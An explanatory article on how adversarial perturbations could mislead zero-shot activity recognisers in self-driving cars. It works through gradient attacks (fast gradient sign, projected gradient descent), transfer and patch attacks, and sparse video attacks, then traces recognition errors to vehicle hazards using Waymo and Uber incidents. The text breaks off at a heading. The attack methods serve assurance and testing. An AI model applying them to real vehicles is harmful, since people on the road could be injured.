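# Adversarial perturbations and zero-shot activity recognition in self-driving cars: how the danger arises and how to assure against it

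## What zero-shot activity recognition is and how a small change to the input can mislead it

In zero-shot activity recognition, a model identifies what people in a video or image are doing from a description of the activity, without having had labelled examples of it. Self-driving cars are an obvious use for it, since people beside a road do far more things than anyone can film and label in advance, but errors there could hurt someone. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err. In *ATZSL*, a paper on making zero-shot models harder to attack, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2019) warned that if a car used a zero-shot activity recogniser, adversarial examples of the unseen activities "could allow an attacker to cause the car to take unwanted actions".

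That sentence was an illustration in the paper's introduction. The experiments used photographs, 37,322 of 50 kinds of animal and 11,788 of 200 kinds of bird, and involved no video or cars. Zhang and colleagues did have reason to expect trouble, because earlier theoretical work had shown that a model needs more data to resist altered inputs than to handle ordinary ones, and there is no data for an unseen activity. But the experiments measured wrong outputs from the perception model (model-level failures), which are different events from the wrong movements of the car (vehicle-level failures) that the warning is about.

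### From picture to description to class

A seen class is a category with labelled training examples, and an unseen class has none. A class description, which papers often call a "prototype", takes the place of the missing examples. It is a list of attributes or a piece of text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of somebody who knows horses and stripes and can recognise a zebra at first sight after hearing that it looks like a horse with stripes.

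For activities, the attributes are mostly postures and movements. Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021), in *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition*, give the example of kicking, which involves a moving leg and a twisting upper body. Some writers use "action" for a simple movement by one person and "activity" for something more complex that several people do together. Estevam, Pedrini and Menotti (2019), in their survey *Zero-Shot Action Recognition in Videos*, found that usage was not settled and treated the two as one subject.

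*Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for still images, which also applies to video. A neural network first turns the input into features, a long list of numbers that summarise shape, texture and, for video, motion. A further layer turns the features into predicted attributes, with one number for each attribute. The program then compares the predicted attributes with every class description and picks the closest match. The model trains only on seen classes. It learns what a raised arm looks like from the seen activities that involve one, and uses that knowledge to recognise unseen activities whose descriptions include a raised arm.

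"Nearest" usually means the highest cosine similarity. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result depends only on the direction in which each list points, and it reaches 1 when the directions coincide.

Suppose a road worker faces the car with one arm up, and the two unseen classes are "stop" and "come forward". The model predicts 0.9 for "arm raised", 0.6 for "palm towards car" and 0.5 for "forearm sweeping". For "stop", the products add up to 1.5, the lengths are 1.19 and 1.41, and the score is 0.89. For "come forward", the products add up to 1.4 and the score is 0.83, so the model outputs "stop".

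| Class | Arm raised | Palm towards car | Forearm sweeping | Score for (0.9, 0.6, 0.5) | Score for (0.9, 0.5, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| "Come forward" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

If the palm attribute falls by 0.1 and the sweep attribute rises by 0.1, the two scores swap and the answer becomes "come forward". Shifts of more than 0.05 in these directions are enough to change the answer. The raised arm is the model's highest-confidence prediction, but it cannot separate the two classes because both descriptions contain it. The decision therefore depends on two attributes that the model predicts with less confidence, and the two answers call for opposite behaviour from the car. An attacker cannot edit the attributes directly and must instead find a change to the picture that shifts them.

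Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could also tamper with the descriptions of unseen classes, since these do not come from pictures. If the attacker changes the description of a zebra to "a horse without stripes", the recogniser will miss every zebra, even in unaltered photographs.

### When a familiar class is also a possible answer

The example allowed only two answers, both unseen classes. On a real road, most of what people do is familiar, so the model has to consider seen classes as well as unseen ones. Researchers call this harder case generalised zero-shot recognition.

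Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, measured how much accuracy on unseen classes falls when seen classes are also possible answers. On a set of animal photographs, their best method correctly classified 73.4% of the pictures from unseen classes when it could choose only among those classes, but 0.4% when it could choose among all classes. Its accuracy on seen classes stayed at 81.0%. On bird photographs, accuracy on unseen classes fell from 54.4% to 13.2%. This happens because the classifiers for seen classes are trained without pictures of unseen classes as counterexamples. They don't learn to give such pictures low scores, so their scores tend to exceed those for the unseen classes.

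Chao and colleagues proposed a simple remedy, which is to subtract a fixed number from the score of every seen class before comparing. This number is the calibration offset, usually written γ. The rule becomes: pick the class with the highest value of

score(class) − γ, if the class is seen; score(class), if it is unseen.

Setting γ to zero changes nothing. A very large positive γ rules out every seen class, and a very large negative γ rules out every unseen class.

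If the road worker example also includes a seen class, "waving hello", with all three attributes present (1, 1, 1), that class scores 0.97 against the prediction (0.9, 0.6, 0.5). It beats "stop" at 0.89, so the car mistakes an instruction for a greeting. An offset of 0.1 lowers "waving hello" to 0.87, and "stop" wins again. But the same offset can cause the opposite error. Someone who really is waving hello might produce the prediction (0.9, 0.8, 0.5), which scores 0.97 for "waving hello" and 0.92 for "stop". With the offset, the car mistakes that greeting for an instruction to stop. No value of the offset γ removes both errors, so whoever sets it is choosing which one to have more of, and a benchmark of animal photographs doesn't help with that choice for a street.

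### Text in place of attribute lists

Attribute lists are hard to use for activities. Estevam and colleagues note that annotating video takes more work than annotating pictures, that a varied set of activities needs many attributes, that nobody knows in advance which attributes matter, and that the method does not scale. Some attributes are also invisible. The standard animal list that Zhang and colleagues used includes "smart", which no model can reliably detect in a photograph.

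Many researchers therefore turned to word vectors, lists of numbers that a program derives from the way words occur together in large bodies of text. These are available for any class name without extra work, but using them reduces accuracy somewhat. For example, when Estevam and colleagues averaged the vectors of the words in each class name, the result for "pommel horse", a piece of gymnastics apparatus, was close to that for "horse race", while the results for "horse race" and "horse riding" were far apart.

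Vision-language models, which train on images or video together with text, largely replaced both methods. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known early example. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained to predict which text belongs with which image. To classify a picture, a user supplies the class names as text and takes the most probable match. The scoring rule has barely changed, since CLIP scales the lists of numbers from the two networks to length one before multiplying them, which again gives a cosine. The text network's output replaces the attributes that a person used to write down.

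Adding an activity then only requires typing its name. In *Exploring Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Action Segmentation*, Unmesh, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) used 14 models to match individual video frames to candidate action labels in this way, without training for the task, and then smoothed the matches over time. *Novel Semantic Prompting for Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2026) replaces the bare label with a fuller description in ordinary language. The formal definition has not changed, so labelled videos are still provided only for seen classes, and the model is tested on unseen ones.

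Other vision-language models answer in sentences, and driving researchers now study these too. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) studied three, including Dolphin, which was made for driving. Such a model may have no list of classes, and its errors are wrong descriptions, which are harder to count than wrong labels.

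### What "unseen" means after pretraining

Almost every modern recogniser starts from a network already trained on a large dataset. If that dataset contained the activity, the claim that the recogniser can identify it without having seen examples is doubtful.

Gowda and colleagues checked this for video. At the time, researchers trained most recognisers on Kinetics-400, which has clips in 400 labelled classes, and tested them on three smaller sets. Kinetics overlapped with 70 of the 101 classes in UCF101 (a set of 13,320 YouTube clips), 29 of the 51 in HMDB51 and 13 of the 16 in the Olympics set. Some overlapping classes had different names, such as "typing" in UCF101 and "using computer" in Kinetics. When Gowda and colleagues tested six methods only on classes without overlap, all six did worse, by between 1.1 and 8.9 percentage points. *Cross-modal Representation Learning for Zero-shot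 Action Recognition* (2022) reports that a model reached 69.2% on UCF101 when trained on all 700 Kinetics classes, but 58.7% when trained on the 664 that remained after the overlapping ones were removed.

Those researchers could read the list of classes. A model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web has no such list, so someone has to search the captions and images. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, did so for 4,029 concepts, including the UCF101 activities, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. The models performed better on concepts that occurred more often in pretraining, and each tenfold increase in occurrences brought roughly the same gain in performance. The pattern held after they removed the training samples most similar to the test pictures. They concluded that the success of these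 models does not amount to zero-shot generalisation.

This weakens the term but does not make it useless. For a vision-language model, "unseen" can safely mean only that the developers supplied no labelled examples of the class. A raised palm for "stop" must appear in many captioned pictures, but a flagman's signals at a rural level crossing probably appear in very few. On the evidence of Udandarao and colleagues, the model will perform worst on rare signals like these. A good average over common activities is therefore little evidence of how well the model recognises rare ones, which are the reason for wanting zero-shot recognition in a car.

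### How a small change misleads the model

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, designed to make the model err. It is often too small for a person to notice. The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the change. Digital images store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 4 means that each value can rise or fall by at most 4. Zhang and colleagues tested budgets of 1, 2 and 4 and treated anything up to 8 as imperceptible.

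In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why such a small change can be enough. Much of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. Suppose an image has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes about 150,000 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose every weight has a size of 0.01. An attacker who can change each value by up to 4 brightness levels can move each number by 0.016. If every change raises the sum, the total shift is about 24, even though no single pixel changes visibly. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the sum by about 0.06, because it mostly cancels itself out. A real network is not one long sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave enough like one for the reasoning to hold. They changed the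 answer of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, with a perturbation of about one brightness level.

To find the right direction for every pixel at once, the attacker uses the gradient. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer for input x moves away from the correct class y. The gradient ∇ₓL records, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase the loss. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

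x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer computes the loss for that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes. The choice of wrong answer matters for a car because turning "stop" into "come forward" might do harm, even if turning it into some random activity may not.

The gradient is only accurate close to the current input, so one large step can miss. The repeated attack takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

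xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), each step changes every pixel value by one level, and a budget of 4 takes five steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues added random starting points inside the budget and argued that the method, projected gradient descent, is the strongest attack that uses only gradients. This method has since become the standard test of a defence, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

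The same procedure works against a zero-shot recogniser. Peng and colleagues compute the loss from the cosine scores, and the gradient runs back from those scores through the attributes and features to the pixels. In the road worker example, the procedure would find the small change to each pixel that lowers the attribute "palm towards car" and raises "forearm sweeping".

A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists within the budget, but a failed attack does not prove that none exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times on each of several images. The losses it reached were close together, with no outliers, which is encouraging, but the researchers conceded that the search could have missed a much worse perturbation.

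### What the attacker has to know

All these formulas need the gradient, and computing it requires access to the model's internals. An attack with that access is called a white-box attack, and one without it is called a black-box attack. A black-box attacker may send the model many inputs and estimate the gradient from its outputs, or may build the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. When it does, the perturbation is said to transfer. This often happens even between models with different designs and training data, which Goodfellow and colleagues also attribute to the models' shared linear behaviour.

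Keeping a car's software secret therefore protects it only partly. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, studied an attacker who knows nothing about the target's task, training data or answers, and has only the public video model from which the developers started. The attacker designs a perturbation to distort that model's features, and whatever the developers built on the model inherits the distortion. Further training moves the model's gradients away from those of the public version, which can weaken the perturbation, so Lu and colleagues had to design an attack that compensates. The less closely the two models are related, the less one can infer about the target from a successful attack on the public model.

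A budget of 4 levels per pixel assumes an attacker who can edit the image after the camera has taken it. Someone at the roadside can only change the scene, usually with an adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern that covers one area of the scene and misleads the model. A patch doesn't need to be faint, so its designer can use any colours, but it must work from changing distances and angles as the car approaches. Bin Jahlan and colleagues cite several studies in which patches on roads or vehicles caused object detectors to err. Testing a car against one kind of attack can't replace testing it against the other.

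### What video adds

A video is a stack of images, so an attacker has more numbers to alter than in a single image and can choose how to spread the change across frames. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018), by its own account the first work on adversarial video, tested how few frames an attacker needs to alter. It attacked recognisers that pass information from each frame to the next, using UCF101 videos and full access to the model. With 40 frames per clip, altering 8 frames misled the model on every test video, altering 4 on 91.8% of them, and altering one on 59.7%. The change in each frame was stronger when fewer frames were altered, rising on average from 0.07 across all 40 frames to 1.93 in a single frame. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reported success rates of 99.5% to 100% from altering one frame against I3D,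 another widely used video model.

The network also misclassified unaltered frames, because its memory carried the disturbance forward. Wei and colleagues found that designs with longer memory were easier to attack. The effect faded over time, and in one of their examples the network classified the last four frames correctly again.

A gesture recogniser needs memory because some activities can only be identified by their motion. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* that a model can often guess "riding a bike" from one frame with a bike in it, or "cricket bowling" from the pitch. Most activities in UCF101 can be recognised from a single frame in this way. Nobody can tell dropping something from picking it up by looking at the first frame. Traffic gestures often depend on motion too, since "forearm sweeping" is a movement and a still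 picture of a raised arm fits "stop", "come forward" and "waving hello" about equally well.

Attackers can target motion directly. Bin Jahlan and colleagues compare neighbouring frames to find the regions that move, then alter those regions so that the features of one frame no longer agree with those of the next. The aim is to make a model confuse the order of events, for example by reporting that a pedestrian crossed after a vehicle stopped when the pedestrian crossed before. They counted an attack as successful when the wording of the model's description changed enough, and no vehicle acted on the descriptions. This measure does not distinguish a harmless change, such as "slow down" becoming "reduce speed", from one that reverses who has the right of way.

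## Working out which recognition errors would make the vehicle act dangerously

To find out whether a recognition error is dangerous, an engineer has to trace its effect from the recogniser's output to the car's movement. The engineer needs to know which component receives the output, how the car's plan changes, and whether another sensor or rule would block the new plan. The answers depend on how the manufacturer has connected the recogniser to the rest of the software.

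### Three designs

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of separate modules. Perception software finds and identifies objects using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Prediction software estimates where each object will go, planning software computes a path for the car, and control software turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking.

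In a chain like this, one module passes an activity label to the next. If the recogniser labels the road worker's gesture "stop", a rule in the planner holds the car, and if the label changes to "come forward", the rule releases it. An engineer can trace the error by reading the rule. Prediction software might also use the label, predicting that a person "directing traffic" will stand still and a person "crossing" will walk into the lane. One wrong label could then change both the instruction and the person's predicted path. There may also be no rule for gestures. Tandon and colleagues argue that these pipelines do not explicitly model compliance with human instructions. In such a car, the gesture has no effect whether or not it is read correctly.

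In another design, a vision-language model advises the planner. It outputs text or a list of numbers, which a learned planner combines with other inputs. The planner has no explicit rule for using the advice, so the engineer has to compare the paths the car plans with and without it. The same wrong advice might make no difference on an open road but change the car's decision at a junction. Advice can also be correct when the model starts processing and wrong by the time it reaches the planner. At 30 miles per hour a car covers about 13 metres in a second, and an officer can change from "stop" to "go" in that time.

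An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into driving commands. It need not produce any output that means "stop", so there may be no recognition error to trace. The engineer instead has to list the dangerous movements and search for scenes that produce them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* criticises pure end-to-end designs because it is hard to understand how they reach decisions. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is criticising an approach it does not use, but the difficulty is real for anyone doing this analysis. An advantage of end-to-end designs is that they need not reduce a gesture to one label, which throws away details, such as hesitation, that a later module might have used.

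### What Waymo has published about its own system

Waymo's cars combine features of all three designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes two components that interpret the scene. A sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and reacts quickly. A slower vision-language model, the Driving VLM, uses camera data to interpret rare and complicated scenes. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini model and fine-tuned it on driving data. Both components feed a World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. A separate layer checks those paths before the car follows one.

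Waymo's example of a rare scene is a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes around it may be physically clear, so the encoder alone might not detect a reason to avoid driving past. The Driving VLM can add a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. *10 AI Lessons* gives an example closer to activity recognition, in which an officer uses hand signals at the scene of a collision. The model supplies only "hints" about what the gestures mean, because Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning.

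In the first of these two examples, a false report of a burning vehicle makes the car more cautious and usually leads to a detour, but a false report that an officer is waving the car through could make it less cautious. Neither document explains whether the Driving VLM's hints can only restrict what the car does or can also permit it to proceed, or how much weight the decoder gives them. The system diagram in *ML at Waymo*, a conference presentation (Tsui, 2026), lists embeddings, which are numerical features that people can't read directly, alongside the text and "rationales". An engineer who checked only the text could miss an error in the embeddings.

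The checking layer would stop some errors. According to *10 AI Lessons*, it tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Suppose the Driving VLM misreads an officer's "stop" as "come forward". The encoder still detects the officer as a solid object, so the layer should reject a path that runs into them. But it might allow a path that passes beside the officer into an empty junction, because that path breaks no physical limit and, if the light is green, may break no coded traffic rule.

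Waymo calls the layer independent, but according to *Demonstrably Safe AI*, the World Decoder produces signals for checking paths, and the system's lists of objects and their attributes help with the check. If the layer relies on the same perception as the planner, one misleading input could make both fail. The published description leaves unclear how much perception they share.

The two documents also do not mention deliberate attacks or zero-shot recognition. Waymo claims that the hints help with situations "far outside its standard training data", but this may not be zero-shot recognition, because the fine-tuning may have included labelled hand signals. An officer's "stop" would then be a seen class. The largest models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. A test of a large model would therefore not directly measure the smaller one in the car.

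### Six activities and the errors that matter

The table below applies this tracing to six activities. A miss means the recogniser fails to report an activity that is happening, and a false alarm means it reports one that is not. The severity ratings are judgements for a car at ordinary city speeds: "high" means a death or serious injury is plausible, "medium" means a minor injury, damage or an obstructed emergency vehicle, and "low" means a delay. The last column lists safeguards that could catch the error, if the manufacturer has built them in and they work.

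| Activity | Error | What the car may do | Severity | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer signals "stop" | Miss | Enters a junction that the officer has closed | High | Lidar or radar, if someone is in the path; a red light, if there is one |
| | False alarm | Stops at a green light | Low, or medium with close traffic behind | A check that the person is in the road and in uniform; a remote worker |
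| Officer signals "reverse" | Miss | Stays and blocks an ambulance | Medium | Siren detection; a remote worker |
| | False alarm | Backs towards people or traffic | High | Rear sensors; a rule against reversing in a traffic lane |
| Road worker's flag means "stop" | Miss | Enters a work zone or meets oncoming traffic | High | Cones and signs; a map of planned works; lidar |
| | False alarm | Waits at an open lane | Low | Absence of cones; a remote worker |
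| Children board a school bus | Miss | Passes the bus as a child steps out | High | Flashing lights and stop arm; lidar, once the child is visible |
| | False alarm | Waits behind a parked bus | Low | Lights off and stop arm folded |
| Pedestrian waves the car on | Miss | Waits for someone who is also waiting | Low | A second look after a few seconds |
| | False alarm | Moves off as the pedestrian steps out | High | Collision check; the pedestrian's right of way |
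| Person lies in the road | Miss | Drives over the person | High | Lidar; a rule against driving over any sizeable object |
| | False alarm | Brakes hard for a bag or a tarpaulin | Low, or medium on a fast road | Lidar measurement of height and shape |

The recogniser creates danger when it misses an activity that should keep the car still or falsely detects one that sets it moving. A single calibration offset cannot suit both kinds of activity because, for activities absent from its training data, a larger offset makes the recogniser miss fewer signals to stop but falsely detect more invitations to go. An engineer who uses zero-shot recognition in a car would need to set different levels of evidence for restricting the car and for letting it move.

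In the road worker example, mistaking "stop" for "come forward" combines two dangerous errors, since the recogniser misses an instruction to wait and reports an instruction to move that the worker never gave. In an average accuracy figure, this counts as one mistake, the same as confusing two kinds of greeting.

The traffic rules in the last column are also less dependable than they look. Tandon and colleagues point out that police officers can overrule traffic lights, so a car that obeys officers must sometimes drive through a red light. The designer therefore has to let a recognised gesture switch off the rule that would otherwise stop the car from acting on a false "come forward". Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, asks what happens if the person waving the car through a red light isn't a police officer. An impostor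 would not need to alter any pixels, because the car could do the wrong thing even if the recogniser identified the gesture perfectly. The system therefore has to recognise authority as a separate task from recognising the movement.

### Errors that already happen on the road

Several of the errors in the table have happened on public roads, apparently without an attacker. The best records come from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. A maker that finds a safety defect files a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update.

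In November 2026 Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to people directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before the filing. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet.

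According to that account, the car recognised the officer's instruction correctly, at least at first, and the difficulty arose when the officer disappeared from view. An instruction to wait still applies when a van hides the person who gave it, so the software has to store the instruction and decide when it ends. A test that scores each video clip separately would not detect this fault. An attacker might also exploit it without changing one gesture into another, by making the recogniser miss the officer for a few frames.

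An earlier crash is harder to interpret. In November 2024, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA (2024), one of its cars in San Francisco stopped for an officer directing traffic in a crosswalk just as the light turned red. The car then reversed about one car length, and the report records a collision involving a pickup truck, with no injuries. The car might have misread a gesture as "reverse", or it might have backed up to clear the crosswalk.

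Tandon and colleagues collected other incidents from news coverage, public hearings and city records. In 2022, police in San Francisco pulled over a driverless car for driving at night without headlights, and it moved forward briefly after the officer walked away. In testimony from 2024, another car "drove away from police officers during a vehicle stop", and others drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. Tandon and colleagues assign each incident to perception, planning or control, but worked from public accounts rather than the vehicles' logs. A car that moves during a police stop may have failed to recognise the officer, or may have recognised the officer and tried to find a safer place to park, and the two cases would need different remedies.

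#### School buses

The school-bus cases are the most fully documented. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, which the bus signals with flashing red lights and a folding stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the regulator's investigation, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car with nobody at the wheel approached the right side of a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and away along its left side, passing close to children getting off and then the extended stop arm.

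According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus moved off again because the software calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle. Waymo did not attribute this to a failure to recognise the bus or its signals. A feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing such vehicles began to act at the wrong moment after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

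The car could therefore still pass the bus even if the stop arm and flashing lights, the safeguards listed in the table, worked properly, because another rule took priority. The error was in judging the bus's intention, so more accurate recognition of buses or boarding children would not have fixed it.

Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, published a preliminary account of one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past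 while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The table lists a remote worker several times as a possible safeguard, but in Austin the car had correctly waited until the remote worker gave the wrong answer.

The case is still open. In November 2026 NHTSA began a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had completed the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the query replaces the 2025 investigation and is not a finding of a defect. According to the same article, Waymo says its cars have received no such citations since March.

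#### Closed lanes and a rolling roadblock

Waymo's cars have also driven into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six events in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars passed between the cones that closed a lane. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars described travelling along the construction lane at 70 miles per hour. The recall gives the cause as failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A better recogniser would help with the first fault, but a car with the second would detect the cones and still drive between them.

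By 29 June every affected vehicle had new software that addressed both. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. On 10 November a Waymo car tried to overtake police running a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it. Hogan explains that in a rolling roadblock, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips throughout the country.

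A rolling roadblock is a good example of what a recogniser might have to identify from a description. It is uncommon, people perform it with vehicles instead of their bodies, and each part looks like ordinary driving. Hogan, who had never seen one before moving to California, was confused by the first but slowed down and stayed behind the police. That response did not require knowing what the activity was called. A rule such as "do not overtake an emergency vehicle that is weaving with its lights on" would cover this case even if the recogniser failed.

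#### A person whom the software could not classify

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows that a car can hit an object even when its lidar is able to detect it. An Uber test vehicle struck Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the vehicle's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and at each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

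The label decided how the software used what the sensors had measured. The table lists lidar as the main safeguard if the recogniser misses a person lying in the road, but with or without an attack, lidar will work as a safeguard only if the planner avoids large objects whatever their label. In a system like Uber's, a perturbation that made a classification flicker between two wrong answers could do as much damage as one that held it on a single wrong answer. The 2018 software is long out of use, so the crash is evidence of how such a failure can unfold, but little evidence of how often current cars would fail this way.

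### What the incidents can say about attacks

NHTSA's recall reports, the NTSB's accounts and the list compiled by Tandon and colleagues attribute none of these errors to a deliberate attack. This is weak evidence that no attack has occurred, because investigations start with something a person has noticed. A news report, for example, prompted NHTSA's school-bus investigation. A witness would not see a change of four brightness levels, and passers-by might take a printed patch for a sticker or an advertisement. To find out whether an attack caused an error, someone would have to run the recorded sensor data through the software again with the suspicious part removed. Waymo owns the affected cars and did the engineering analysis behind the recalls itself. The space for the cause of the defect is blank on both recall forms, although the description of the defect gives some explanation.

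The records also aren't enough to calculate an error rate. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, but a rate would require the number of times the cars met a loading school bus or an officer directing traffic. Crash statistics can't substitute for that rate. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but that figure wouldn't include any of the 12 school-bus citations, because none involved a crash.

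The incidents do prove that some wrong judgements about human activity get past every safeguard and move the car. For accidental errors, the expected number that do so is

uncaught errors = encounters × chance of a misreading × chance that nothing else catches it

Suppose that a fleet meets 1,000 officers' stop signals a week and misreads one in 500, and that other safeguards catch nine out of ten misreadings. The fleet then misreads two signals a week, and one misreading goes uncaught every five weeks. An attacker can choose the encounter and cause the misreading. If the attack always fools the recogniser and the safeguards work as well as before, one attempt in ten makes the car move despite the signal. Making the recogniser ten times more accurate on ordinary inputs would cut uncaught accidental errors to about one a year, but would not by itself reduce the attacker's success rate.

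The one-in-ten figure assumes that the safeguards work as well against an attack as they do against an accidental error. If a safeguard uses the same camera image or the same features as the recogniser, a single perturbation may defeat both. This makes an officer's "stop" at a green light one of the most exposed cases in the table. The camera is the main sensor that can read the gesture, the traffic light permits the car to go, and the junction may look empty until the arrival of the traffic the officer is clearing it for.

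## Measuring how well unseen activities are recognised before any attack

To measure how much harm an attack does, a tester has to know how often the recogniser errs without one. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, showed three vision-language models 62 short video clips of an actor making traffic gestures. Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of them, and VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail", the gesture for calling a taxi, for 53. An attack meant to make Qwen2 answer "stop" would therefore appear to succeed on 90% of these clips even if it changed nothing in them.

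A tester can avoid this mistake by counting only the answers that the attack changed. If the attacker wants any wrong answer, the measure is

attack success rate = (clips right before the attack and wrong after it) / (clips right before the attack)

If the attacker wants one particular answer, the tester leaves out the clips that already received it. Either way, the recogniser needs a reasonable score before the attack. VideoLLaMA2 was right on about nine of the 62 pieces, too few to learn much about an attack.

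### Building a test for activities without training examples

Scoring a recogniser on an unseen activity requires labelled examples of that activity. The recogniser still counts as zero-shot if it never trains on them, so the usual solution is to keep a small labelled set only for scoring. *Activity-Aware Attributes for Zero-Shot Driver Behavior Recognition* (Reiss, Roitberg and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first benchmark of in-cabin driver behaviours that a model had not seen in training. Combining attributes with word vectors improved the recognition rate by 2.79%.

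The developer has to keep every clip of the test classes out of training. Training on half the clips of a flagger's "slow" signal and testing on the other half measures ordinary recognition. The developer also has to remove training classes that differ from a test class only in name, such as "typing" in UCF101 and "using computer" in Kinetics.

It helps to hold out two groups of unseen classes, one for choosing settings, such as the calibration offset or the wording of the prompt, and one that is used only once, for the final score. People try many prompts. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), which tests how well vision-language models recognise road conditions, compared several prompting strategies on a custom labelled set before comparing models. If a developer picks the best prompt on some clips and reports its score on the same clips, the score will probably be too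 high.

A tester cannot hold a class out of a vision-language model that has already been pretrained. The tester can search the pretraining data for the activity if the data are open, but most commercial models' data are not. Testing on new recordings ensures that the model has not seen those clips, though it may have seen the activity many times. Once the recordings are public, later models can train on them, so the test no longer ensures this for those models.

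The test set also needs people who are not signalling. Bossen and colleagues cite a finding that pedestrians communicate explicitly in 2.7% of road crossings. Suppose a recogniser detects 90% of gestures and also reports a gesture for 5% of the people who make none. About 95% of its reports would be correct in a test with equal numbers of both groups, but only about a third would be correct on a street where 2.7% of people gesture.

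#### Scores for each class

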